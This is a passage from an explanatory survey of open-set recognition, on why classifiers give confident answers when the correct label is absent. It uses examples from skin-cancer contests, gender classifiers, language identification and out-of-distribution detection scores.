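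Suppose that in the last region the logit for "60s" is 0.3α and the logit for "40s" is 0.1α + 1, so the gap is 0.2α − 1. The confidence in "60s" is then 0.73 at α = 10, 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50, although the input has gained no new sign of age.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and the usual forms of pooling. It assumes that no two labels have identical weights v in a region, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network. The result holds for almost every direction x. The exceptions are directions in which two labels' scores tie for the steepest rise. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded.

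Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up noise images before real networks labelled them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit network, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. So scaling can produce confident errors on valid images too, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

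Temperature scaling can't remove the effect. Dividing the logits by 2 halves each gap between them, but roughly doubling α restores it. A reject option based on confidence fails for the same reason. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all their logits approach zero, so the confidence approaches its minimum, 1/K.

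Newer architectures can fall outside the theorem. Layer normalisation, a common component, rescales a layer's values to a standard spread, so multiplying the input no longer multiplies all later values by the same factor. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. Their proof concerns infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number, not classifiers. Bounded logits can also still give high confidence. With two labels, a logit gap of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993.

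### Far inputs and near inputs

The ReLU theorem has little bearing on the 75-year-old patient's X-ray, which lies close to the training data because its pixel values are in the usual range and it shows the same anatomy. The high confidence comes from renormalisation over the listed classes, which would give "60s" a probability of 0.90 even in a model that extrapolated perfectly. A radial basis function network would not lower this confidence, because many training X-rays lie near this one.

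Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, estimated how much extrapolation contributes to failures on common benchmarks. They trained networks on each of five small image collections and tested them on the other four. A score based on how evenly softmax spreads its probability reached an average AUROC of 0.884. A probability density fitted to the network's last-layer features, which can flag any input whose features are rare in the training data, reached 0.926. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation and to ambiguity among the known classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect score, to overlap, where unfamiliar images have the same features as familiar ones.

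This split assumes the fitted density is accurate. The unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections, such as clothing for a network trained on digits. Overlap would presumably matter more if the absent classes resembled the known ones.

Pearce and colleagues also explain why the top softmax score works as well as it does. A deep network learns to respond to the features that distinguish its training classes. Most unfamiliar images lack these features or combine them in unusual ways, so the responses are weaker, the logits lie closer together and the confidence falls. Simple two-dimensional drawings of a few clusters are misleading because they leave the network no features to extract. But this effect gives little protection in the case of the 75-year-old, whose X-ray probably has the features the age model responds to.

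Many benchmarks of the period tested mainly inputs very unlike the training data. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, object that a detector can pass such tests by detecting that the pictures come from another collection. They drew 266 known and 266 absent classes from ImageNet, which removes this difference of source. But they chose the two groups from opposite sides of a tree of visual similarity, so the absent classes still tend to look unlike the known ones.

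### Training on stand-in outliers

If a network has no reason to give low confidence outside its classes, training can supply one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a large collection of other images to the training data as stand-ins for the unknown. For each stand-in x′ the target is flat, with probability 1/K for every label. The loss for a familiar example x with label y and a stand-in x′ is

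−log p_y(x) − λ × (1/K) × (log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

where λ sets the weight of the second part (0.5 for images). With two labels, the sum multiplied by λ is 0.69 if the network gives the stand-in 0.5 and 0.5, and 2.31 if it gives 0.99 and 0.01. The network still has no label for "none", but a flat output makes the top softmax score low.

The networks for small images trained on a sample from 80 million pictures collected from the web, and the network for scenes trained on photographs from ImageNet's wider set of about 22,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a λ that left accuracy on the known classes almost unchanged. Averaged over eight kinds of unfamiliar image, the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.893 to 0.978. The results for particular kinds differ a great deal:

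| Training classes | Unfamiliar images | AUROC without stand-ins | AUROC with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.918 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.714 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| 365 kinds of scene | ImageNet objects | 0.630 | 0.865 |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

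The method made almost no difference in two cases where the absent classes resemble the known ones. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 contains cars and other trucks. For the 69 unseen kinds of scene, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pictures would also reject 87.5% of the familiar ones, compared with 87.3% before the extra training.

The CIFAR-10 network did improve on CIFAR-100, but the stand-ins from the web collection may have helped more on this test than stand-ins would in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the collection, but other pictures of the same kinds of object could have remained, so some stand-ins may have belonged to the test classes.

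In the age example, the ideal output depends on the choice of stand-ins. Suppose they include patients aged 70 and over in their natural proportion, with the same weight as other patients. Then 95% of the people whose X-rays look like the 75-year-old's have a flat target, and the ideal output for "60s" becomes 0.045 + 0.95/2 = 0.52, close to an even split. If all the stand-ins are holiday photographs, none of them looks like this X-ray and the ideal output stays at 0.90. The drawback of including the older patients is that a patient in their 60s with the same X-ray would also get 0.52.

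Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of outliers used in training mattered more than their number. They exposed a CIFAR-10 network to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, then to 30 and to 50. Detection improved markedly up to 30 classes and barely after that. Making artificial outliers by adding noise to the training images did not work, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern.

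Hein and colleagues had more success with smoothed noise images, but again only for inputs far from the training data. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every label on these images, which cut its average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum with ten labels. Average confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.327 on house numbers, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100. A stronger version, which also trained on the highest-confidence images it could find near each noise image, left confidence on CIFAR-100 at 0.764.

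Tuning can hide this dependence on the kind of unknown. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. It reports that ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, with 95% of familiar images accepted. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, ODIN's settings were specific to each source of unfamiliar images, and a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will appear cannot choose settings that way.

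### Overconfidence in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent classifiers still give high confidence to inputs from absent classes. *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) tested classifiers of anonymity-network traffic on services left out of training. On Freenet, these unknown services typically got a confidence of about 98%, and their scores overlapped almost completely with those of known services. On Tor, the scores were partly separate, at about 68% for unknown services and 81% for known ones. The confidence ranking that Hendrycks and Gimpel relied on can therefore be useful on one network and nearly useless on another, even for the same kind of task.

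Confidence on familiar inputs has also moved closer to 1, which leaves less room to rank inputs by confidence. In *ADS-C* (2026), the median top probability of a CIFAR-10 network was above 0.99999. A network with 200 labels, built on a strong pretrained model, had a median of 0.9996, compared with 0.994 for a network trained from scratch with 100 labels. *ADS-C* concludes that confidence depends on the quality of the model and not on the number of labels, but three networks that differ in several ways are weak evidence for that. With scores this high, a detector has to rely on differences several decimal places down, and rounding can turn the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs into exactly 1. Pearce and colleagues avoided this by dividing the logits by ten before applying softmax, which raised AUROC by at most 0.8 percentage points in their tests.

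Other recent work concentrates on near inputs. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to unknown classes that overlap known ones in feature space. They made small random changes to a trained network's weights and measured how much its output moved. This separated known from unknown inputs well when the classes were distinct but less well when they overlapped, so they added two classifiers trained on inputs already flagged as unknown. The method requires a batch of unlabelled data that contains the unknown classes, which a developer may not have before deployment.

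Pseudo-labelling can also make the problem worse. In this method, a network labels new data and then trains on the labels it gave with high confidence. If the new data contain absent classes, the wrong labels it confidently gives them become training examples. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) studied this with labels arranged in a tree, where a network can give an unfamiliar animal a broad label instead of a species name. Early in training, the network often gave unseen classes a suitably broad label, but it later became overconfident and gave them increasingly specific, incorrect labels.

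## 2019 and 2020: three tests in which the right label was missing

Many of the benchmarks above combine unrelated image collections, which makes it hard to judge from them how forced answers turn out in practice. Better evidence came in 2019 and 2020 from skin-cancer diagnosis, commercial face analysis and the collection of text from the web.

### Skin diseases outside the eight training classes

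The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs contests for programs that diagnose skin lesions from photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that cuts out glare from the skin. Entrants in the 2019 contest got 25,331 training images in eight classes. Three are cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), one is a patch of sun damage that can turn into cancer (actinic keratosis), and four are benign (moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions).

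The ISIC (2019) contest rules also listed a ninth class, "None of the others", which had no training images. The teams therefore knew that the test would contain diseases outside the other eight classes, and they had a label for those diseases.

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. In the main task, 64 teams submitted 129 sets of predictions for 8,238 test images. The images from classes absent from the training data showed scars, inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, infections, benign growths, and normal variants such as patches of darker or lighter skin. They all came from a Barcelona hospital that had also supplied training images, so a program could not identify them just from an unfamiliar camera or clinic.

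This is how the 25 highest-ranked algorithms labelled these images on average, in per cent:

| Label given | All untrained | Scars | Inflammation | Benign growths | Normal variants | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 32 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 13 | 12 |
| Actinic keratosis | 15 | 19 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| None of the others (correct) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Benign keratosis | 9 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 18 |
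| Melanoma | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 31 | 7 |
| Mole | 8 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Dermatofibroma | 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Vascular lesion | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

The three cancers make up 47.1% of the labels, or about 62% with actinic keratosis included, although most of the lesions were harmless. For scars alone, the three cancers make up 57%. Labels like these could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

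Combalia and colleagues think colour probably explains why basal cell carcinoma was the most common label overall. These cancers are pink, as are most scars, inflamed patches and benign growths. The normal variants, which include darkened skin, were most often labelled melanoma, a cancer that is usually pigmented.

The results for moles fit this explanation. The algorithms labelled 24% of unpigmented moles as basal cell carcinoma, compared with 2.6% of pigmented ones. Among images from classes missing from the training data, the difference was smaller, at 36% without pigment and 25% with it, so pigment can't be the whole explanation.

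The labels also varied with the lesion's position on the body. The algorithms labelled 28% of untrained lesions on the head or neck as actinic keratosis, compared with about 10% of those on the torso. They labelled 57% of those in the mouth or on the genitals as melanoma, compared with 3% on the torso. These are correlations within one set of images, and recolouring the same photographs would be a more direct test.

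Combalia and colleagues point out that 11% correct is close to what random guessing among nine labels would achieve. A more informative comparison is how often the same algorithms gave "None of the others" to diseases they *had* trained on. This ranged from 1.8% for moles to 8.1% for squamous cell carcinomas, and averaged 5% over the eight classes. So the algorithms used the label about twice as often on untrained diseases as on trained ones. They could distinguish the two somewhat, but not nearly well enough to rely on.

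### Four figures for the ninth class

The success rate on the untrained images is 11%, 6%, 1% or 1.6%, depending on which algorithms one counts:

- 11% is the average of the 25 highest-ranked algorithms.
- 6% is the average of all algorithms in a comparison with dermatologists, which drew on 1,269 of the test images.
- 1% is the median of all submissions.
- 1.6% is the result of the entry that won the contest.

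A mean of 6% and a median of 1% can occur together if most algorithms almost never used the ninth label correctly and a few used it much more often. For example, 80 algorithms scoring 1% and 20 scoring 26% would produce this mean and median.

The scoring may explain the odder result, that the winner did so much worse than the average of the top 25. The contest score was the average of nine success rates, one for each class, so an algorithm that never used the ninth label lost at most a ninth of the possible score. Using the label could lose more points than it gained. Suppose a team sets a threshold that flags 11% of the untrained images but also lowers the success rate in each of the other eight classes by two percentage points. The ninth rate rises by 11 points and the other eight fall by a total of 16, so the score falls by about half a point. A team without a good detector could therefore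 score higher by leaving the ninth label almost unused.

The winning team tried to build a detector by training a model on pictures it had collected of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had used stand-in outliers. These pictures may have been too unlike scars and eczema to help. Other teams let an image belong to none of the eight classes, or estimated which images were outliers using Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. None of them had examples of the test images from untrained classes to help choose a threshold.

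The overall score also makes the failure look small. On the Barcelona images, the median submission scored 0.49 without the untrained diseases and 0.42 with them. Adding a ninth class with a success rate of zero would by itself lower 0.49 to 0.44. A reader who saw only the two totals could easily miss that the typical algorithm recognised about one in a hundred images of the untrained diseases.

Eighteen dermatologists also classified test images, in rounds of 30 that each included about five from the untrained classes. They put 26% of the untrained-class images in the ninth class, compared with 6% for all algorithms and 1% for the top three. The top three algorithms did better than the dermatologists on five of the eight trained classes, recognising 91% of basal cell carcinomas, for instance, compared with the dermatologists' 70%.

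The dermatologists probably did better because they already knew what a scar or a patch of eczema looks like, whereas most of the algorithms had to recognise that an image belonged to none of the eight classes without having learned any others. Even so, the dermatologists mislabelled about three quarters of the images from outside those classes. They were working from single photographs, so they might well do better in a clinic.

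### Gender classifiers with two outputs

Among skin lesions, a scar differs from a carcinoma in ways that a biopsy can detect. In face analysis, however, the photograph may contain no evidence that the right label is missing.

Several companies sell services that take a photograph of a face and return attributes such as age and gender. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten services for analysing faces and labelling images. Every gender classifier it found had only two labels, which were "masculine" and "feminine" in Clarifai and "male" and "female" in the others. When a service reported a probability for its answer, that probability was always at least 0.5, the lowest possible value for the more likely of two labels.

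They then tested four of the classifiers on 2,450 public photographs from Instagram, with 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures. Each photograph showed one face clearly. They counted "male" as correct for men and trans men and "female" as correct for women and trans women.

| Hashtag | Is the right label available? | Average correct | Lowest and highest service |
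|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | yes | 98.3% | 95.1% and 100% |
| #man | yes | 97.6% | 95.4% and 99.4% |
| #transwoman | yes | 87.3% | 77.4% and 94.3% |
| #transman | yes | 70.5% | 61.7% and 76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | no | 0% | – |

The last row is zero by definition, because no output of these services could be right for the 1,050 pictures in these groups.

The errors on trans men look more like population shift, because the label "male" was available. Scheuerman and colleagues infer that the companies' training pictures contained few or no trans people. If so, more varied pictures could raise the 70.5% accuracy for trans men, but not the 0% accuracy for people whose gender had no label.

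### Why a confidence threshold does not help here

A threshold can only use what is in the photograph. Suppose that, among people who look the same in a photograph, 2% are nonbinary and 98% are women. They all get the same score, so no threshold can separate the 2% from the rest. It will either label everyone "female" or withhold the label from everyone, even if the model's probabilities are all exactly right, including the 2%. An X-ray of a 75-year-old at least tends to differ from one of a 65-year-old, but gender, in the sense of how people identify, may not show in the face at all.

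A threshold would reject pictures whose scores are nearly tied, even though the right label may well be on the list. Clarifai scored one picture of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for one gender and 0.49997 for the other, so a threshold of 0.6 would have rejected it.

Comparing several services doesn't solve the problem either. Amazon's classifier labelled one agender person female, while the other three labelled the same person male. But all four labelled a genderqueer person female, although the person's caption asked readers not to use "girl" or "she". The classifiers had no access to the caption, and the face did not give that information.

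### The dispute over the labels

If no threshold can find the missing class, the remaining options are to change the labels or to limit what people use them for. Scheuerman and colleagues, who criticize the binary classifiers, discuss several ways of doing this.

The argument for more labels starts with the harm of mislabelling. Many people in the Instagram sample wrote about the distress of being misgendered, and a system that automatically repeats the mistake could add to that distress. If "nonbinary" were an output, a correct answer would at least be possible. The companies' general image-labelling tools already allow several labels for one picture, including seemingly contradictory ones such as "boy" and "daughter", so the technology does not require a choice between two labels.

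The main objection to a longer list is that it still assumes gender is visible. A classifier with a "nonbinary" label would have to guess from appearance who should get it, and would presumably learn a stereotype. The list would also be hard to finish, since seven people whom the researchers asked for gender terms came up with more than twenty. And a classifier trained to recognise trans people could help someone exclude them from a public toilet or stop them at a border. Scheuerman and colleagues favour broader gender concepts in image labelling, but they take these objections seriously and argue that no data set could be universally inclusive.

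Another proposal is to label only what the picture shows, such as "person", "beard", "make-up" or "dress". This avoids the problem of a missing gender class, because a photograph can show whether someone is wearing lipstick, whatever their gender. Such labels may also suit some customers better. A company that sells make-up presumably wants to reach people who wear it, and the label "female" is a poor way to identify them.

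But labels for visible features take more work to use. A developer has to handle a changing list of labels instead of one field with two values, and a missing label doesn't show that the feature is absent. Labels for objects can also imply a person's gender. IBM's included "women's shorts" and "halter (women's top)". Google's service had no gender classifier, yet it gave the label "lady" to a trans man with long hair and make-up. A developer can also still infer gender from a label such as "beard".

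Using two labels is easiest to defend when the purpose is limited and nobody acts on an individual's label, as when someone wants to know whether a photo archive shows far fewer women than men. If 100 of the 10,000 people in the archive are nonbinary, labelling them as women or men can change the share of women by at most one percentage point. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that gender classification may be relevant to reducing gender bias, and that a correct label may feel affirming to some trans men and women. They add that designers should consider which biases a system leaves invisible. If the archive left out nonbinary people, a two-label survey could not reveal this, because it would have no category for them.

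Part of the disagreement is about what the label means. The zero in the table is based on treating people's own descriptions of their gender as the truth. Clarifai called its attribute "gender appearance", and if "feminine" means only that a face looks more feminine than masculine to most viewers, the label could be correct for a nonbinary person, and the true class would not be absent. But people seldom use the label in only that sense. A developer who receives "female" from a service may store it as a fact about the person, which would be wrong for someone whose gender is not among the available labels.

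### Text in a language the model does not know

Language identification means naming the language of a piece of text. Developers use it to sort web pages into collections for building translation systems and language models. By 2020 the task looked almost solved on standard tests. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained a model at Google on 1,629 languages. Its median F1 (the score that macro-F1 averages over labels) was 97.9% on held-out text.

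Web text was much harder to label. The team ran a model with 224 languages over about 100 billion documents and found most of the resulting collections unusable. People who knew the languages checked samples of the text collected for 17 of them. The median precision, the share of text with a given label that is actually in that language, was 5.5%.

Part of the reason is that so few pages are in rare languages. Suppose 10,000 of 100 billion pages are in one such language, and a model finds 99% of them but gives the same label to 0.01% of the other pages. It collects 9,900 right pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so less than 0.1% of the collection is in the right language.

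Some of the wrong pages are ordinary errors. The model had a label for English, but half of the "Oromo" collection consisted of English sentences that used "essay" at least three times, because short letter sequences in that word are very common in Oromo, a language of East Africa.

Other pages had no right label. Caswell and colleagues use the term "out-of-model cousin" for a language that the model lacks but that resembles one it has. Most of their "Uyghur" text was Kazakh and Kyrgyz written in Arabic script. The model had been trained on these two languages only in Cyrillic, and Uyghur was its closest match in Arabic script. This is a borderline case of an absent class because it depends on what the label means. The right label was missing if "Kazakh" means Kazakh in Cyrillic, but if it means Kazakh in any script, the right label was available and only the script was unfamiliar, as in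 a population shift.

The model also had to label text that isn't in any language, and it tended to assign each kind of junk to a particular language. Most of the "Aymara" and "Turkmen" text was misrendered characters, "Ilocano" contained large amounts of garbled program code, and "Fula" was full of web addresses.

The team first checked each sentence against a word list for its labelled language. One filter kept a sentence if at least 20% of its words were on a list of known words. Another required at least one distinctive word, such as "wetin", which is common in Nigerian Pidgin but does not occur in English. These filters can reject a sentence without having a better label for it. The team also trained a larger neural network, partly on the noisy web text, and used it to check the labels again. Median precision rose to 52.5% with the first filter, 47.5% with the second and 71.2% with the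 network.

Results for individual languages varied widely around these medians. Precision for Aymara rose from 2.1% to 94.6% with the network, while no method got Swiss German above 16%. No filter was effective for Guinea-Bissau Creole. The language resembles Portuguese, which is common on the web, and Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole for which the model had no label. Word lists are poor at filtering out closely related languages because these share many of the same words.

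### More labels and a label for noise

One remedy for a missing language is to add it. In *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) trained a model on text in 1,832 languages. It worked acceptably for 1,665 of them, but still used the other 167 labels when classifying text. Even a label too unreliable for building a collection can keep some text from being labelled as a better-known related language. A later version has more than 2,000 labels.

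Researchers who compare two models usually remove test sentences in languages that either model lacks, so the test contains no absent classes. Kargaran and colleagues also tested models with those sentences left in. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, CLD3, an older Google model, had an average F1 of 0.922 over 100 languages in the usual test, but 0.544 over the same languages when the other sentences were included. GlotLID's average fell from 0.952 to 0.868. CLD3 has only 103 labels, so most of the other languages in the test were absent classes for it.

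The new test also let a model answer "undetermined" when its confidence was below a threshold. With the best threshold tested, CLD3 recovered only to 0.618 and GlotLID to 0.903, so having more labels helped far more in this test than being able to answer "undetermined".

As in the plant contest, the threshold also removed some correct labels. On FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences, a threshold of 0.5 cut GlotLID's average false positive rate from 0.0029 to 0.0010 but lowered F1 from 0.957 to 0.924. That trade-off may be worthwhile when building a collection of text in a rare language, because false positives add up quickly on the web.

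As with pictures, thresholds work best on inputs far from the training data. GlotLID's Cherokee training text did not use the Cherokee syllabary. Given sentences in the syllabary, the model often output "Mandarin", but it spread its probability almost evenly over languages with other scripts, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so its confidence was low enough for a threshold to catch easily.

In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) revised a smaller model after people inspected web text that its previous version had sorted. The label for Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy, had become what they call a "trash bin" for text from elsewhere. In the Declaration of Human Rights test, the old version assigned this label to 31% of the samples marked as Occitan. Inspection showed that four of the seven "Occitan" translations were in Francoprovençal, a language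 from the same part of Europe that the model had no label for. The error had been hard to see because the test data was also mislabelled.

The old version had a label for Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many people write it in Latin letters, and about half of the web text it labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script. After the new version added a label for Latin-script Serbian, the share of non-Bosnian Twitter accounts labelled Bosnian fell from 80% to 23%. But the new version correctly labelled only 31% of the Serbian accounts, because Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are so alike that some texts contain nothing to tell them apart.

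Fedorova and colleagues made three other changes:

- They merged some varieties. Eight labels for Arabic dialects became "Arabic", two for Persian became one, and so did Bambara and Dyula, two West African languages whose speakers can understand each other. A text in a dialect that never had its own label can now get a correct but less specific one, like the ship that counts as a "vehicle".
- They added a "not-a-language" label and trained it on examples of noise.
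- They withheld the label when the highest softmax probability was below 0.5.

The model also applied the noise label to real language. It often labelled the words of some speakers in Balkan parliaments, who used long, colloquial sentences with little punctuation, as not a language. It did the same to some text in Italian regional languages. These errors matter even if they are few, because builders of such collections want to keep informal writing in small languages.

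Accepting a label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed gave the fewest false positives on the broad tests, but it also discarded a lot of good text, including 45% of the Venetian samples in one test. On the Twitter accounts in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two models never agreed on a correct answer.

### Context as a guide to the missing language

No list is likely to cover all of the world's more than 7,000 languages soon. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop trying to identify a language from the text alone. Knowing where a text comes from often narrows the possibilities to a few languages. A model that used this information could consider rare languages without confusing them with everything else on the web.

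The argument uses Bayes' rule. For each language, a model can multiply the probability of the text in that language by the probability of meeting that language at all, called the prior, and choose the language with the largest product. Suppose a text is 100 times as probable in a rare language (0.01) as in English (0.0001). With worldwide priors of 0.000001 for the rare language and 0.40 for English, the products are 0.00000001 and 0.00004. The model would choose English because its product is 4,000 times as large.

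In an online group that uses only these two languages, about equally often, both priors are 0.5. For the same text, the products become 0.005 and 0.00005, so the rare language scores 100 times higher. A language that isn't on the list has in effect a prior of zero, so no evidence in the text can lead the classifier to choose it.

The paper's main example is Louisiana Creole, which a few thousand people speak and which has an active revival movement on Facebook and Discord. No leading model has a label for it. Automatic translation on social networks often misidentifies it as French, and Google Translate identified a sample sentence as Bambara and produced a nonsensical translation. Users can correct the detected language by hand, but only to one that the service supports, such as French or Haitian Creole. Only a few languages are likely to appear in the Creole groups, so a system that took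 this into account would have a much easier choice.

Dent and colleagues describe two ways to use such knowledge. The strict version removes every implausible language before classification. The softer version raises the prior probability of the plausible languages and leaves a small probability for the rest. Either could work without retraining in older models that learn each language separately, although modeling Louisiana Creole would still require collecting enough text in it. Neither is easy to use with newer models that learn all the boundaries between languages at once, including fastText, the design behind GlotLID and OpenLID.

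The paper is a position paper without experiments, so how much context would help remains to be measured. The strict version can also create a new absent class. If the system considers only Louisiana Creole and English for a group and someone posts there in Spanish, it has to label the post as one of those two languages. The softer version avoids this but allows some of the old confusions to return. Both versions need information about who is writing and where, which Dent and colleagues acknowledge is in tension with privacy. Some communities may also prefer that no system identify their language.

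## 2021 to 2026: detecting that the right label is missing

Often a system gets only the input, without other context, so any sign that the right label is missing has to come from the network's features and logits. Researchers have proposed many ways to turn these into a score, and they disagree about how much any such score can detect.

### Four scores and an example

The top softmax score, the usual baseline, depends only on the differences between logits. Four common alternatives use more of the information:

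- The largest logit is simply the highest of g_1(x), …, g_K(x), before softmax.
- The energy is E(x) = −log(exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K)). High logits give low energy, so −E(x) measures how familiar an input looks.
- The distance to class means compares the features f(x) with the average features μ_c of each training class and takes the smallest distance. The usual version is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c). The matrix Σ describes how features vary within a class, so a departure counts for more in a direction in which class members hardly differ.
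- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from f(x) to the closest training example, or to the k-th closest.

Suppose the age model has only two features. The logit for "40s" is twice the first feature, and the logit for "60s" is twice the second. Four training patients in their 60s have the features (1.5, 3.5), (1.5, 4.5), (2.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 4.5). Their mean is (2, 4), and the standard deviation is 0.5 for each feature. The patients in their 40s have the same features with the two values swapped, so their mean is (4, 2).

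| Input | Features | Logits | Top softmax | −Energy | Distance to nearest mean | Distance to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient in their 60s | (2, 4) | 4 and 8 | 0.98 | 8.02 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Image with weak features | (0, 2) | 0 and 4 | 0.98 | 4.02 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Image with extreme features | (5, 7) | 10 and 14 | 0.98 | 14.02 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Patient aged 75 | (2.1, 4.2) | 4.2 and 8.4 | 0.99 | 8.41 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

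Softmax hardly distinguishes the four inputs. The largest logit and the energy both flag the image with weak features. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends the largest logit because images of unseen classes tend to produce weaker features. But by both scores, the image with extreme features looks more familiar than any real patient, and only the distances flag it. No score flags the 75-year-old, whose features lie well inside the cluster for "60s".

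Energy and the largest logit usually give similar results. The value of −E(x) is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is 0.69 for two labels and 6.9 for 1,000. The difference is close to this maximum when all the labels score about equally.

### Setting a threshold, and what it costs

Using a score as a detector requires a cut-off, often the score that 95% of familiar inputs exceed. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues tested such scores on seizure types missing from training, and set their cut-off using recordings from patients they had kept out of training. Training examples tend to score higher than new ones, so a cut-off based on them would probably reject too many recordings from new patients.

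The share of rejections that are correct depends on how common the absent classes are, which does not affect the AUROC. Suppose a detector rejects 5% of known inputs and catches 60% of unknown ones. If 1% of 10,000 X-rays belong to absent classes, it rejects 60 of those and 495 known ones, so 89% of its rejections are mistakes. If the absent classes make up 20%, it rejects 1,200 unknown X-rays and 400 known ones, so only 25% are mistakes.

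*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost for plankton classifiers. Biologists use these classifiers to estimate what share of a water sample each group makes up, so they care more about totals than single images. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on three image collections, from the Baltic Sea and a Swiss lake, and left some groups out of training. Accuracy on the known groups was 96% to 98%. The top softmax score separated known from unknown images fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.92.

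They then simulated samples of 500 images and compared each group's true and estimated shares, counting "unknown" as a group. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a sample contains 60% of one group, 30% of another and 10% unknown, and the estimates are 70%, 30% and 0%, the error is 0.10.

On the Baltic zooplankton, a threshold chosen to accept 95% of known images gave an error of 0.135. A threshold chosen for the best F1 at spotting unknown images gave 0.498, because it accepted only 43% of the known images in the test. A threshold chosen to reject 95% of unknown images gave 0.695, all of it from known plankton counted as unknown. Chen and colleagues got the lowest error, 0.119, by choosing the threshold that worked best on simulated validation samples. That threshold accepted 92% of known images.

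This method needs validation samples that resemble the water the system will be used on later. It also made almost no difference on the lake images, where the 95% rule was already close to the best threshold for softmax. Changing the score to a version of the distance to class means helped more there, cutting the error from 0.121 to 0.091, although softmax had the higher AUROC.

### The link with accuracy

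Detection may need no special method and may improve as classifiers do. Vaze and colleagues found strong support for this on the small image collections then used as benchmarks. They trained networks on some of the classes, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and tested them on the rest. Across data sets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

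Vaze and colleagues then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied image alterations and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right label to the others. On the hardest benchmark, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the AUROC of the top softmax score rose from 0.577 to 0.827, and the largest logit reached 0.830. The improved classifier beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks. When they gave one of those methods the same improved training, it performed almost identically to the classifier on average. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better training.

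Their theoretical explanation is weaker because a model calibrated on the known classes can have any level of confidence on inputs from other classes, as the perfect age model shows. Since the usual loss produces a calibrated model given unlimited data, they expect a more accurate model to be better calibrated and its low confidence to be a better sign of an unknown class.

The correlation was also weaker in a larger test. For networks with 1,000 ImageNet labels, it was 0.88 on unknown classes close to the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories and 0.63 on more distant ones. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining data included some of the "unknown" categories.

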